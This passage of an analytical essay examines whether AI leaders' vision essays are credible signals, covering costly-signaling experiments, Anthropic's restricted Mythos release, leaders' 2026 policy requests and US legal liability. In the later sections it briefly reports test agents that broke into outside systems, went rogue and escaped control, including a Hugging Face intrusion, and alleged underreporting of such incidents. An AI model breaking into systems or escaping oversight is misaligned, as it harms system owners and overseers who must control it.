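A small cost might achieve nothing because a half-hearted signal shows that the sender wasn't willing to send a bigger one, an explanation Fearon had already suggested. Reducible costs may avoid this problem because the sender can recover even a small cost by following through, and so has a reason to do it. Quek offers this only as a conjecture. If readers of vision essays think the same way, a token donation announced alongside an essay would add little to its credibility, while a modest investment that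 earns a return only if the company keeps its word might add more.

An earlier paper, *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016), reports three experiments in which the experimenter gave some senders a strong interest in the dispute. These senders were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but receivers were no more likely to give in when senders did so. The signal cost 2 on the same 0-to-10 scale, the level that also failed in the later study, so the two results are consistent.

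Receivers seem to understand tied hands better, and to expect that a leader who breaks a public commitment will lose support at home. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans about a foreign leader who threatens a US military base and then backs down. The share who thought the leader's own people would approve was 28.6 percentage points lower than when the leader had made no threat.

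Experienced politicians may react much as the public does. In *Tying hands sinking costs and leader attributes* (2018), Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon surveyed members of Israel's parliament and found that both tied hands and sunk costs affected their judgments. How much they believed a signal also varied a lot with their general views on foreign policy. A legislator who already distrusts AI companies may likewise be less convinced by a costly signal than a colleague who doesn't.

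There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these experiments to vision essays. They measure whether people find a signal convincing, not whether they are right to. Most of them are also about threats, while a safety promise is a reassurance. In *Quick on the Draw*, another survey experiment on the American public, people took the mobilization of a small part of an army as good evidence of hostility, but didn't take the withdrawal of even a large part as good evidence of friendliness. A company that wants people to believe in its restraint may therefore need a larger signal than the threat experiments suggest.

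Pure sunk costs are also rare outside the laboratory. In *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, Altman and Quek (2024) reviewed the standard examples in the literature and found almost no clear cases. (This Altman is Dan Altman, a political scientist.) Governments would rather spend the money on something useful, such as improving their odds of winning a war or paying part of its cost in advance. AI companies probably do the same. Safety research, for example, can also make a product more reliable. Such spending costs a company less than the headline figure, because the company recovers some of the money whether or not it is sincere.

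### Two early cases from AI

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report for CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. Toner was also on OpenAI's board at the time. They classify a public commitment to test models as tying hands, and building test facilities as sinking costs. Tools that account for the chips in data centers impose installment costs, and investing in models whose workings people can understand is a reducible cost. The report's summary defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender bears a cost if it backs down. Read strictly, this definition covers tied hands but leaves out sunk and installment costs, which the sender bears even if it keeps its word.

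The report compares two company decisions. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published a "system card", a document about the model's risks and what the company had done to reduce them. The report describes the system card as a weak signal of commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed it and seemed to push other companies into cutting corners. By Spence's test, a system card could be a good signal in principle, since an honest list of faults hurts a company with many faults more than one with few, but outsiders can't easily tell what a company has left out.

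Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET counts the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost and the delay as a credible sign of its commitment to safety. In Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, Amodei similarly says that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of the decision.

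Anthropic gave up a lot by delaying its product, but the strength of a signal depends on how much the sender expected to lose. Before ChatGPT, hardly anyone knew how large the consumer market would be, so Anthropic may have expected to lose much less. Outsiders also can't easily see a product that a company isn't selling, and the delay could influence them only once they heard about it. But a company has little reason to try to impress people who aren't watching, so a private decision that comes to light later can be better evidence of its priorities than a public gesture. The delay could also have had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or a product that wasn't ready.

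### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made its next well-known act of restraint very public. On 7 April 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called this a departure from how companies had previously released such models.

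The announcement included all four kinds of cost:

- Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups, which is a sunk cost.
- It offered up to $100 million of free use and gave up public sales for as long as the restriction lasted, which are installment costs.
- It promised a public report within 90 days, which is a tied-hands cost.
- It planned to develop safeguards that would let it offer models of this class widely. That is close to a reducible cost, because a company that waits for safeguards to work can then earn back what it spent on them.

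Anthropic published no estimate of the revenue it gave up, but the amount was probably smaller than it looks. The $100 million is a list price. Once the free use ran out, participants were to pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, so $100 million would buy 800 billion tokens of output. Supplying them presumably costs Anthropic less than that. The number of paying customers also grew, since Latent Space's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports an expansion to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries.

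The public waited nine weeks, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. *‘Releasing a model this capable comes with risks’* (Barlow, 2026) describes the release as bringing Mythos-class AI to ordinary users with extensive safety controls. Until then, customers could still buy Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the company lost only the extra sales that a better model would have brought. It lost even less if it didn't have enough computing power to serve everyone.

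The restriction also brought a lot of favorable attention. Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model, which it had never done for a model it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The independent developer Simon Willison titled a blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). The State of AI, a website about the industry, argues that the decision also impressed corporate security chiefs, who vet AI suppliers before their companies buy. It offers no sales figures, but the argument is plausible, and a few large contracts could make up for many lost subscriptions.

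Whether a less careful company could have done the same depends on the kind of company. The first kind has a mediocre model and wants people to think it is dangerously powerful. Withholding the model would cost such a company less than it cost Anthropic, because few people would have bought it, so the forgone revenue fails Spence's test. But a bluff would have been hard to sustain, because Anthropic let outsiders check its claims. Its partners could try the model themselves. Anthropic also described flaws that software maintainers had since fixed, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It published cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the details of many unfixed flaws. These hashes will let anyone confirm later that Anthropic had the details in April. The release is therefore strong evidence that the model was as capable as Anthropic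 said.

The April decision to restrict the model is weaker evidence about Anthropic's character. Suppose Hasty had built an equally powerful model. By restricting it, Hasty would have lost the same sales and gained the same publicity. It would also have avoided blame if criminals had used the model to break into hospitals, so it might have delayed the release out of self-interest alone. The decision does count against the idea that Anthropic would sell anything as soon as it could, but it does much less to show whether Anthropic cares about the victims of cyberattacks or about its own reputation. Hasty would have found it much harder to keep its model restricted for a year while a rival sold an equivalent one.

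Later restrictions are even harder to interpret because the US government became involved. Anthropic suspended its new Mythos-class models on 12 June, according to Willison (2026), and iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* links the withdrawal to a US export control order. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that OpenAI's limited release of its GPT-5.6 models reportedly came at the government's request. Careful and Hasty would both have strong reasons to comply with an official request, so we learn little about either when they do. The April decision is more informative than the later ones because its announcement mentions discussions with US officials but no instruction from them.

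### When AI can write the essay

Length and polish used to suggest that someone had put in time and knew the subject. They are weaker evidence of this now that AI systems write well, and they were never good evidence that an executive would keep a promise.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured a similar change on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a price. The paper scored how closely proposals for coding jobs fitted the job description. Before AI writing tools became common, tailoring a proposal well took effort, and the freelancers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. Employers favored tailored proposals. An increase of one standard deviation in tailoring improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as a $26 cut in price, on a site where bids ranged from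 $30 to $250.

After the tools spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it stopped predicting whether the person they hired would finish the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort. To estimate the effect, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information. In that market, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

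AI writing tools can make a pitch a better or worse signal of expertise. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, and asked employers and investors to judge the writers' expertise. On average, access to ChatGPT increased the judges' errors by 4 to 9 percent, because it made the pitches better but also more alike. Among writers from countries where English isn't the main language, however, it helped experts more than non-experts, and the judges became more accurate. As Spence's condition implies, the effect depends on whether the tool makes a good pitch easier to write mainly for experts or for non-experts.

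The change is probably smaller for vision essays than for freelancers. The head of a large company could always pay someone to write 20,000 elegant words, so readers had little reason to treat them as proof of his own effort. Now a small company can produce them too, and an AI company can do it with its own product. The judges in the ChatGPT experiments responded by asking for evidence that is harder to produce than text, such as background checks and market research. A reader who wants to know whether an executive understands biology could give more weight to a long live interview with a biologist, where bluffing would be harder.

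A specific promise is no easier to break because AI drafted it. Even if Claude drafted Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators access, Anthropic would still have to let them in or explain why it hadn't.

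## What do AI leaders gain by publishing these essays?

How much readers should believe AI leaders depends on what the leaders want, and people who write about AI companies disagree about that. Some critics think the leaders want investors' money and that even their warnings of disaster are advertising. Others suspect them of seeking rules that will hold back competitors. An essay may also attract staff. The leaders say they are trying to persuade people of something true and important.

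More than one of these explanations can be right. A sincere warning may also raise a company's valuation, so evidence that an essay helped the company doesn't show that its author doubts what he wrote. A more useful question is whether he would have written the same thing if it had hurt the company.

### Warnings of doom as advertising

Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that investors who have spent so much on AI need to believe it is enormously powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could kill everyone. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) calls this "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. Marx (2026) adds in *Big AI Wants You to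 Believe It Could Destroy the World* that disaster stories win press coverage and impress investors.

None of them gives figures showing that investors paid more because of a warning. Anthropic was close to a $1 trillion valuation when Amodei published his June 2026 essay, according to The New Republic, but its products had also improved a great deal during the years he had been issuing warnings.

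The timing of some essays slightly supports the charge. Zuckerberg published his 2025 essay hours before Meta's earnings call, according to Field, a reporter for The Verge. BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI* notes that Amodei's June 2026 essay appeared one day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta was opening the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, when Zuckerberg published his August 2026 essay. But a leader who only wanted people to listen would also publish when reporters were already paying attention.

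The advertising theory is worse at explaining why only some leaders issue warnings. If talk of extinction reliably sold AI, Meta should be using it too. Instead, Zuckerberg launched a campaign in July 2026 with a video ad that includes the line "Call us optimists, call us dreamers." According to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026), the ad presents some competitors as promoting fear. Critics also see self-interest in his optimism. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* describes a future "that is primarily good for Meta".

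Perhaps the companies have different customers. Businesses and governments may want the most powerful system, while Meta needs billions of ordinary people to feel comfortable with its AI. If both fear and cheerfulness can be marketing, a reader can't judge an essay's sincerity from its tone. Warnings can also put people off. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* says AI founders now seem baffled when the public takes them at their word.

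The best evidence that Amodei's warnings are sincere predates his company. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 62-page debate from October 2013 in which Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate. He made a similar argument nine years later in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman's 2015 warning was more flippant. Capital Brief quotes him as saying that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

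Alexander also shows that people with no AI company to promote are worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI that year, risked $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement clause so that he could speak freely. He probably wouldn't have taken that risk if he had privately thought the danger was invented.

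Alexander concludes that the marketing stories are "clearly false". His evidence defeats the claim that AI leaders invented the danger to sell their products. It is less effective against Serazio, who accepts that the risks can be real but thinks the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not". Jacobin also accepts that the insiders who issued warnings in September 2026 were speaking in good faith. It argues that a sincere fear can become a reason to build the technology, because people who consider themselves conscientious conclude that someone worse will otherwise build it first. Amodei's record since 2013 does not rebut that argument, because a belief can be convenient even if he has held it for years.

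A related charge is that talk of doom draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, gives data centers and military uses as examples. The charge may be true of the news coverage, but it doesn't fit some of the essays well. Amodei's June essay also asked for limits on AI in warfare and domestic surveillance, and Zuckerberg spent several paragraphs on data centers.

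### Friendly rules and willing recruits

According to Alexander, the most popular cynical explanation is *regulatory capture*, in which a company obtains rules that protect it from competition. Even rules that apply to every company could do this. If testing a model costs $10 million, that is 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a lab that earns $10 billion a year, but 20 percent for one that earns $50 million.

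The proposals that Hassabis and Amodei made in July 2026 are less suspicious than this example, because both would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities. A rule meant to hurt small competitors would not include that exemption. The proposals would still burden a small company that caught up with the leaders, or one that gave its best model away and earned little from it.

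Critics suspect OpenAI of wanting too little regulation. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that critics called the company's April 2026 policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". This suspicion and the suspicion that AI companies want strict rules could both be right, because strict rules might suit one company and loose rules another.

The evidence on recruiting is mostly indirect. Researchers who study technological expectations argue that promising a technology helps attract the investment and talent needed to build it. AI companies employ people who care about more than pay. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was "gambling with our lives", probably gave up millions of dollars in equity, according to Alexander. An essay that persuades people like him to join or stay helps the company.

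### What five leaders asked for in July and August 2026

In the summer of 2026, several leaders made public requests when the US government was about to act on them. The White House had set a 1 August deadline for a voluntary process to review new models. Officials were also considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which rivaled the best American models and was free to download. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests.

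The timing suggests that at least one motive was to influence government. According to Semafor, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also commented on a draft of the review process, so the public texts added to pressure the companies could already apply directly.

One subject of dispute was *distillation*, training a model on another model's outputs. In the table, Altman's requests come from news reports of his visits to Washington, and the other leaders' requests come from texts they wrote or promoted.

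| Leader | What he asked for | What his company sells |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | An industry-funded body to review the most capable models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of deployment in the US; a coordinated slowdown if necessary | Google sells advertising, cloud computing and access to its Gemini models |
| Huang, Nvidia | No premature restrictions on open weights; more computing power for startups and researchers; no sweeping limits on distillation | Chips for training and running AI models |
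| Amodei, Anthropic | Mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models; tighter controls on chips for China; a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation; no ban on open weights | Access to its closed Claude models |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | No delays to American releases; freedom to distill; no ban on foreign open models; continued export controls on chips; early government access to unfinished models | Mostly advertising |
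| Altman, OpenAI | In June, more money for government testing but no required approval before release; in late July, federal legislation and government tools for slowing AI if needed | ChatGPT subscriptions and access to closed models |

The companies' positions on distillation closely match their interests. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it loses if competitors can copy their abilities. In June, it accused the Chinese company Alibaba of "the largest known distillation attack" against it, according to Quartz (2026). Zuckerberg, whose company doesn't depend on selling access to models, wrote in Meta's August essay that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Huang's letter for Nvidia, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also defends distillation, though it accepts targeted measures against unlawful copying.

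Huang's other requests suit Nvidia too. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that people need chips to run open models, and that Nvidia may need those customers as OpenAI and Anthropic try to rely on it less. The letter does not mention chip export controls, which reduce Nvidia's market and which both Amodei and Zuckerberg support.

The match is weaker on testing. Zuckerberg wrote that delaying American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead, and a month is about the longest review that Hassabis proposed. If a month matters that much, Hassabis and Amodei were asking for something that would hurt their own labs. But a delay hurts each lab less when its competitors face it too, and the testing rules in Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* could also cover foreign models. Peers's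 *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* reports that several competitors, including Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, praised the plan. They probably didn't expect it to give Google much of an advantage over them.

The clearest mismatch concerns the proposed ban on Chinese open models, which Amodei and Zuckerberg both opposed even though it would have removed free competitors from the American market. Amodei wrote for Anthropic that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". OpenAI didn't sign Huang's letter at first but had joined by 2 August, when Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signers.

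Altman's position is the hardest to compare with his company's interests because it changed and reports of it differ. In early June, Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026) reported that he planned to argue against mandatory approvals, which suited a company that wanted to release models quickly. After two of OpenAI's agents went rogue, Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he backed legislation to slow AI development. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* describes weaker support, reporting that he was "certainly" supportive of federal legislation but had discussed no specific proposals. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that he wanted the government, not any one company, to decide whether to slow down. It adds that his main topic in meetings with the administration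 was the abilities of Astra, OpenAI's next family of models, so the visit also promoted a product.

### Why a statement against interest reveals more

Suppose a leader asks for mandatory testing, and readers think he is equally likely to be sincere or purely self-interested. A sincere leader asks for the rule he thinks is right, and there is a 50 percent chance that he favors testing. A self-interested leader asks for testing only if it would help his company.

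Suppose readers initially think a leader is equally likely to be sincere or self-interested. A sincere leader would ask for testing half the time, whether it helps or hurts his company, while a self-interested one would ask only when it helps. If testing would certainly hurt the company, a request proves that the leader is sincere. If it would certainly help, a request should lower readers' confidence in his sincerity from 50 to 33 percent. If readers think testing is equally likely to help or hurt, a request should leave their confidence at 50 percent, because both kinds of leader are equally likely to ask. Even a 20 percent chance that testing helps would limit readers' confidence to 71 percent.

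A request that seems to go against a company's interests is strong evidence only if readers are fairly sure that it does. They rarely can be, because a company has many interests and outsiders see only some of them. For example, OpenAI's support for open weights looks like a sacrifice because the company sells closed models, but Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have worried about the government deciding which models companies can offer. A ban on Chinese models might have made it easier for the government to block one of OpenAI's own.

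Amodei's opposition to the ban may also have hurt Anthropic less than it seems. He wrote that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, so the controls he wanted would weaken some of the same competitors. He also wrote the post partly to answer people who had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business, and supporting one would have confirmed their suspicions.

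Amodei's support for testing is better evidence, because he repeated it after government intervention had hurt his company. In June he asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Shortly afterwards, the Commerce Department issued the order that led Anthropic to suspend its Mythos-class models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). A leader who had asked for regulation only to look responsible would have had a good reason to stop asking, but Amodei asked for mandatory testing again in July. He could still have had a commercial reason, since regular tests with known rules might suit Anthropic better than sudden orders.

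A leader also risks little by requesting something that nobody is likely to grant. The New Republic compares the AI companies' proposals to oil companies' support for a global carbon tax that governments had no practical way to introduce. In June it said Amodei's ideas had little chance under President Trump. By late July, Amodei believed the administration had moved toward testing, which made his request riskier for a leader who didn't mean it.

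Small concessions are weaker evidence than requests, because a writer who admits one weakness can seem more trustworthy about everything else. Huang accepts in his letter that "open weights carry real and distinct risks", which sounds like a statement against Nvidia's interest, but he immediately argues that prohibition is the wrong response.

### Do the essays create the authority their authors claim?

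Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, found concessions of this kind in both *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace*, the 2024 essays by Altman and Amodei. The paper uses critical discourse analysis, a method of close reading that examines how a text's wording, framing and omissions support the position of whoever is speaking. Barkett analyzed each essay separately and then looked for what they shared despite their different styles. Altman's is about a thousand words long and confident, while Amodei's is about ten times as long and full of qualifications. Barkett identified four rhetorical moves in both:

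- *Self-exemption*: the author distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Amodei objects to AI leaders who talk like prophets, but goes on to predict that human lifespans could double.
- *Teleological naturalization*: the author presents AI as the place where history was already heading. Altman places the "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and sums up decades of research and investment as "deep learning worked".
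- *Qualified acknowledgment*: the author mentions a risk but doesn't let it affect his conclusion. Altman admits that jobs will change, then points out that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
- *Implicit indispensability*: the author describes a future that needs companies like his, without discussing their revenue or competitors.

Barkett finds it reasonable to read the essays as signals that support a company's valuation and reduce its regulatory risk, but calls this reading "incomplete" because it assumes that a company already has certain interests and writes an essay to serve them. In Barkett's view, the essay also helps to create a new role, the "authorized steward of humanity's technological future", from which the leader then appears to speak. If so, making companies disclose more about their motives would not be enough. Barkett would also have companies appear as commercial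 actors in public forums where others could contest their interests on equal terms.

A signaling theorist could accept much of this and treat authority as one more thing the sender wants. Being seen as humanity's steward may bring access to officials and more freedom to self-regulate. If Altman and Amodei both want that authority, they have reason to send similar messages, a pattern called pooling. Barkett anticipates this reply and argues that the similarity is too deep to be purely strategic, since the essays share a structure even though both leaders had reasons to stand out. But if that structure earns readers' trust, both would have reason to use it.

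The signaling models treat the sender's goals as fixed before he says anything, but Barkett raises the possibility that a leader who repeatedly writes as humanity's steward comes to see himself as one and wants different things. Amodei's remarks from 2013 and 2017 show that he was concerned about AI before he took on the role, though his view of who should manage the danger could still have changed.

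Two essays are not enough to settle this. Barkett attributes their similarity partly to the two companies' position, but Amodei was a vice president at OpenAI before he founded Anthropic, so he and Altman may have learned there how to talk about AI. The paper doesn't include a comparable company that writes differently, and Barkett acknowledges that it doesn't test whether readers accept the authority the essays claim. One of the four moves, self-exemption, also fits Altman poorly. The evidence for it is a sentence admitting that the story won't be entirely positive, which acknowledges risk but doesn't criticize hype.

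The essays from summer 2026 only partly fit the pattern. Altman had traced AI back to people learning to "melt sand", and Hassabis, in an essay announcing a new age for humanity, wrote that "we've essentially found a way to make sand think". But Zuckerberg made his company's importance explicit, naming Meta as the company "primarily focused on building personal superintelligence for everyone" and warning that the balance of power would favor large institutions if other labs led.

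## Which statements can be enforced in law?

A person can enforce a statement from an AI leader's essay in court only if a law covers that statement and the person has the right to sue under that law. In the United States, the main laws that might apply are securities law, consumer protection law, new state statutes on the most capable AI models, and corporate and charity law. Requests to government fall outside nearly all of these because the First Amendment protects petitioning the government, even to burden a competitor.

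Readers usually can't sue a leader for breach of contract, since they gave him nothing in return for his promise. An engineer who turned down another job because of an essay might have a claim for relying on it, but only if the promise was clear and definite, and few are. Most of the other laws are about deception, so courts mostly test whether a leader intended to keep his promise when he made it, though readers tend to care more about whether he keeps it. If he meant it and changed his mind a year later, he has usually broken no law.

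### What investors can sue over

Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, prohibits false or misleading statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It applies to blog posts as well as official filings, and to private companies' shares as well as public ones. An investor who sues must have bought or sold the shares, and must prove that the statement was false or misleading, that the speaker knew this or was reckless about it, and that relying on it caused a loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also sue, and doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. Investors can recover their losses, while the SEC can seek fines and a ban on running a public company.

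Executives sometimes lose these cases. Elon Musk lost a California trial in which Twitter shareholders accused him of defrauding them, and he has asked an appeals court to review the outcome, according to Law360's *Musk Wants 9th Circ. To Weigh Twitter Investor Trial Loss*.

A fact is *material* if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that courts should weigh both the probability and the size of an event that may never happen. Superintelligence would affect an AI company so much that a false claim about it could be material even if superintelligence were unlikely.

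Many sentences in vision essays are unenforceable for another reason. They are *puffery*, meaning statements too vague or promotional for a reasonable person to rely on. Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that no person in history has had as much power as ChatGPT already has, at least "in some big sense". That is puffery because no investor could test it. His claim in the same essay that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours" of electricity is not puffery, because an engineer with access to OpenAI's data centers could check it.

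Statements about safety and good conduct can also be either too vague to enforce or specific enough to support a lawsuit. After regulators found that the insurer Cigna had broken Medicare rules, shareholders sued over its earlier statements about integrity and compliance. A federal appeals court dismissed their suit in 2019 because the statements were too generic to rely on. Massey Energy, a coal company, had repeatedly told investors that safety came first and had cited its accident rates as proof. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, a judge let a shareholder suit go ahead, and the case later settled for $265 million. An AI leader who writes "we take safety extremely seriously" is making a generic statement like Cigna's, but adding test results would make it more like Massey's.

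Leaders also protect themselves by writing "we believe". The leading case is *Omnicare*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But there are three ways an opinion can still create liability:

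- The speaker doesn't actually hold it.
- It contains a false fact, as in "we believe our model is the safest because outside experts tested it", when no experts did.
- The speaker leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion that would conflict with what a reasonable investor takes from it. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

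Suppose a company's head of safety tells its leader that the company can't control its next model, and the leader then writes that he believes it can. A court could find that statement misleading even if he sincerely believed it. One junior employee's doubts probably wouldn't be enough, because investors don't expect everyone at a company to agree with every opinion it states. *Omnicare* was about a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, but appeals courts have since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

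Forecasts by established public companies have further protection. In 1995 Congress created a *safe harbor* for forward-looking statements, which include management's plans as well as its predictions. Investors can't win a suit over such a statement if the company identified it as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, investors have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false, which is harder than proving recklessness.

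The safe harbor covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Zuckerberg's promise of new open-source models therefore has more protection than a similar promise from Altman or from Amodei, whose company has filed a prospectus. Altman and Amodei could rely on an older doctrine under which courts discount forecasts that come with specific warnings. Amodei's 2024 admission that everything he was saying "could very easily be wrong" might help him a little, though courts prefer warnings that name the particular risk. The safe harbor applies only to private suits, so it does not restrain the SEC.

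### What consumer protection law covers

The Federal Trade Commission Act bars companies from misleading reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone lost money. Only the FTC can sue under the Act, and since a Supreme Court decision in 2021 it has had trouble recovering money for a first offense. It usually obtains an order against the practice, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of it.

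In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena lets the agency compare what a company told the public with what its staff told each other, though it isn't an accusation.

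A company could argue that the First Amendment protects an essay about the future of humanity as public debate rather than advertising. Nike tried this argument after a California activist, Marc Kasky, sued it over letters and press releases defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled against Nike because the company had made factual claims about its own operations to people who might buy its shoes. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and Nike settled. By the California court's reasoning, Zuckerberg's promise of a private mode that even Meta cannot see into is a claim about a product, while his argument that spreading superintelligence widely is safer than concentrating it is public debate.

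State attorneys general have moved faster than the FTC. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, with an 83-page complaint described in SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The state alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived users about ChatGPT's dangers (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). The complaint also names Altman as a defendant, which gives him a personal reason to be careful about what he signs. Eight more attorneys general sued in October, according to Tech Policy Press.

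California's suit, filed on 16 November, is closer to the subject of the essays because it concerns what OpenAI said about developing its models. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests "under strict control and with constant oversight", while it missed signs that its agents had already escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27.

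The state is seeking court orders, repayment of improper gains, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI defendants could owe about $265,000 between them. But courts can also count individual communications as violations. Johnson & Johnson had to pay California about $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants because the court counted many thousands of them. A false sentence read by millions of people could in principle lead to a very large penalty, but a court would have to decide how many violations one essay contains.

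### The new laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law to deal directly with what AI companies say about catastrophic risk. It covers *frontier developers*, companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing power, and calls those with more than $500 million in annual revenue *large*. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a specified kind, such as a biological attack.

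California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Sincere but unreasonable statements aren't protected, so the law is stricter on this point than the securities rule on opinions. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only California's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Only large developers face that penalty, although the ban on misleading statements about risk also applies to smaller ones.

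The ban covers some of the most important statements in the essays. Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators access, Pachocki's statement that OpenAI would withhold scaling, and Zuckerberg's plan for independent directors to review new models are all about managing catastrophic risk. The ban doesn't cover promises about free AI, water and data centers. A court might also have to decide whether an essay on a leader's personal website is a statement by the developer. That would be difficult to deny when he uses the essay to announce the company's commitments.

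The ban on misleading statements does little against a sincere promise that a company later abandons. But SB 53 requires each large developer to publish and comply with a *frontier AI framework*, a document explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. If Amodei's promise about evaluators were in Anthropic's framework, the Attorney General could penalize Anthropic for breaking it without proving that anyone had lied. The company could still remove the promise, but it would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which is a modest tied-hands cost.

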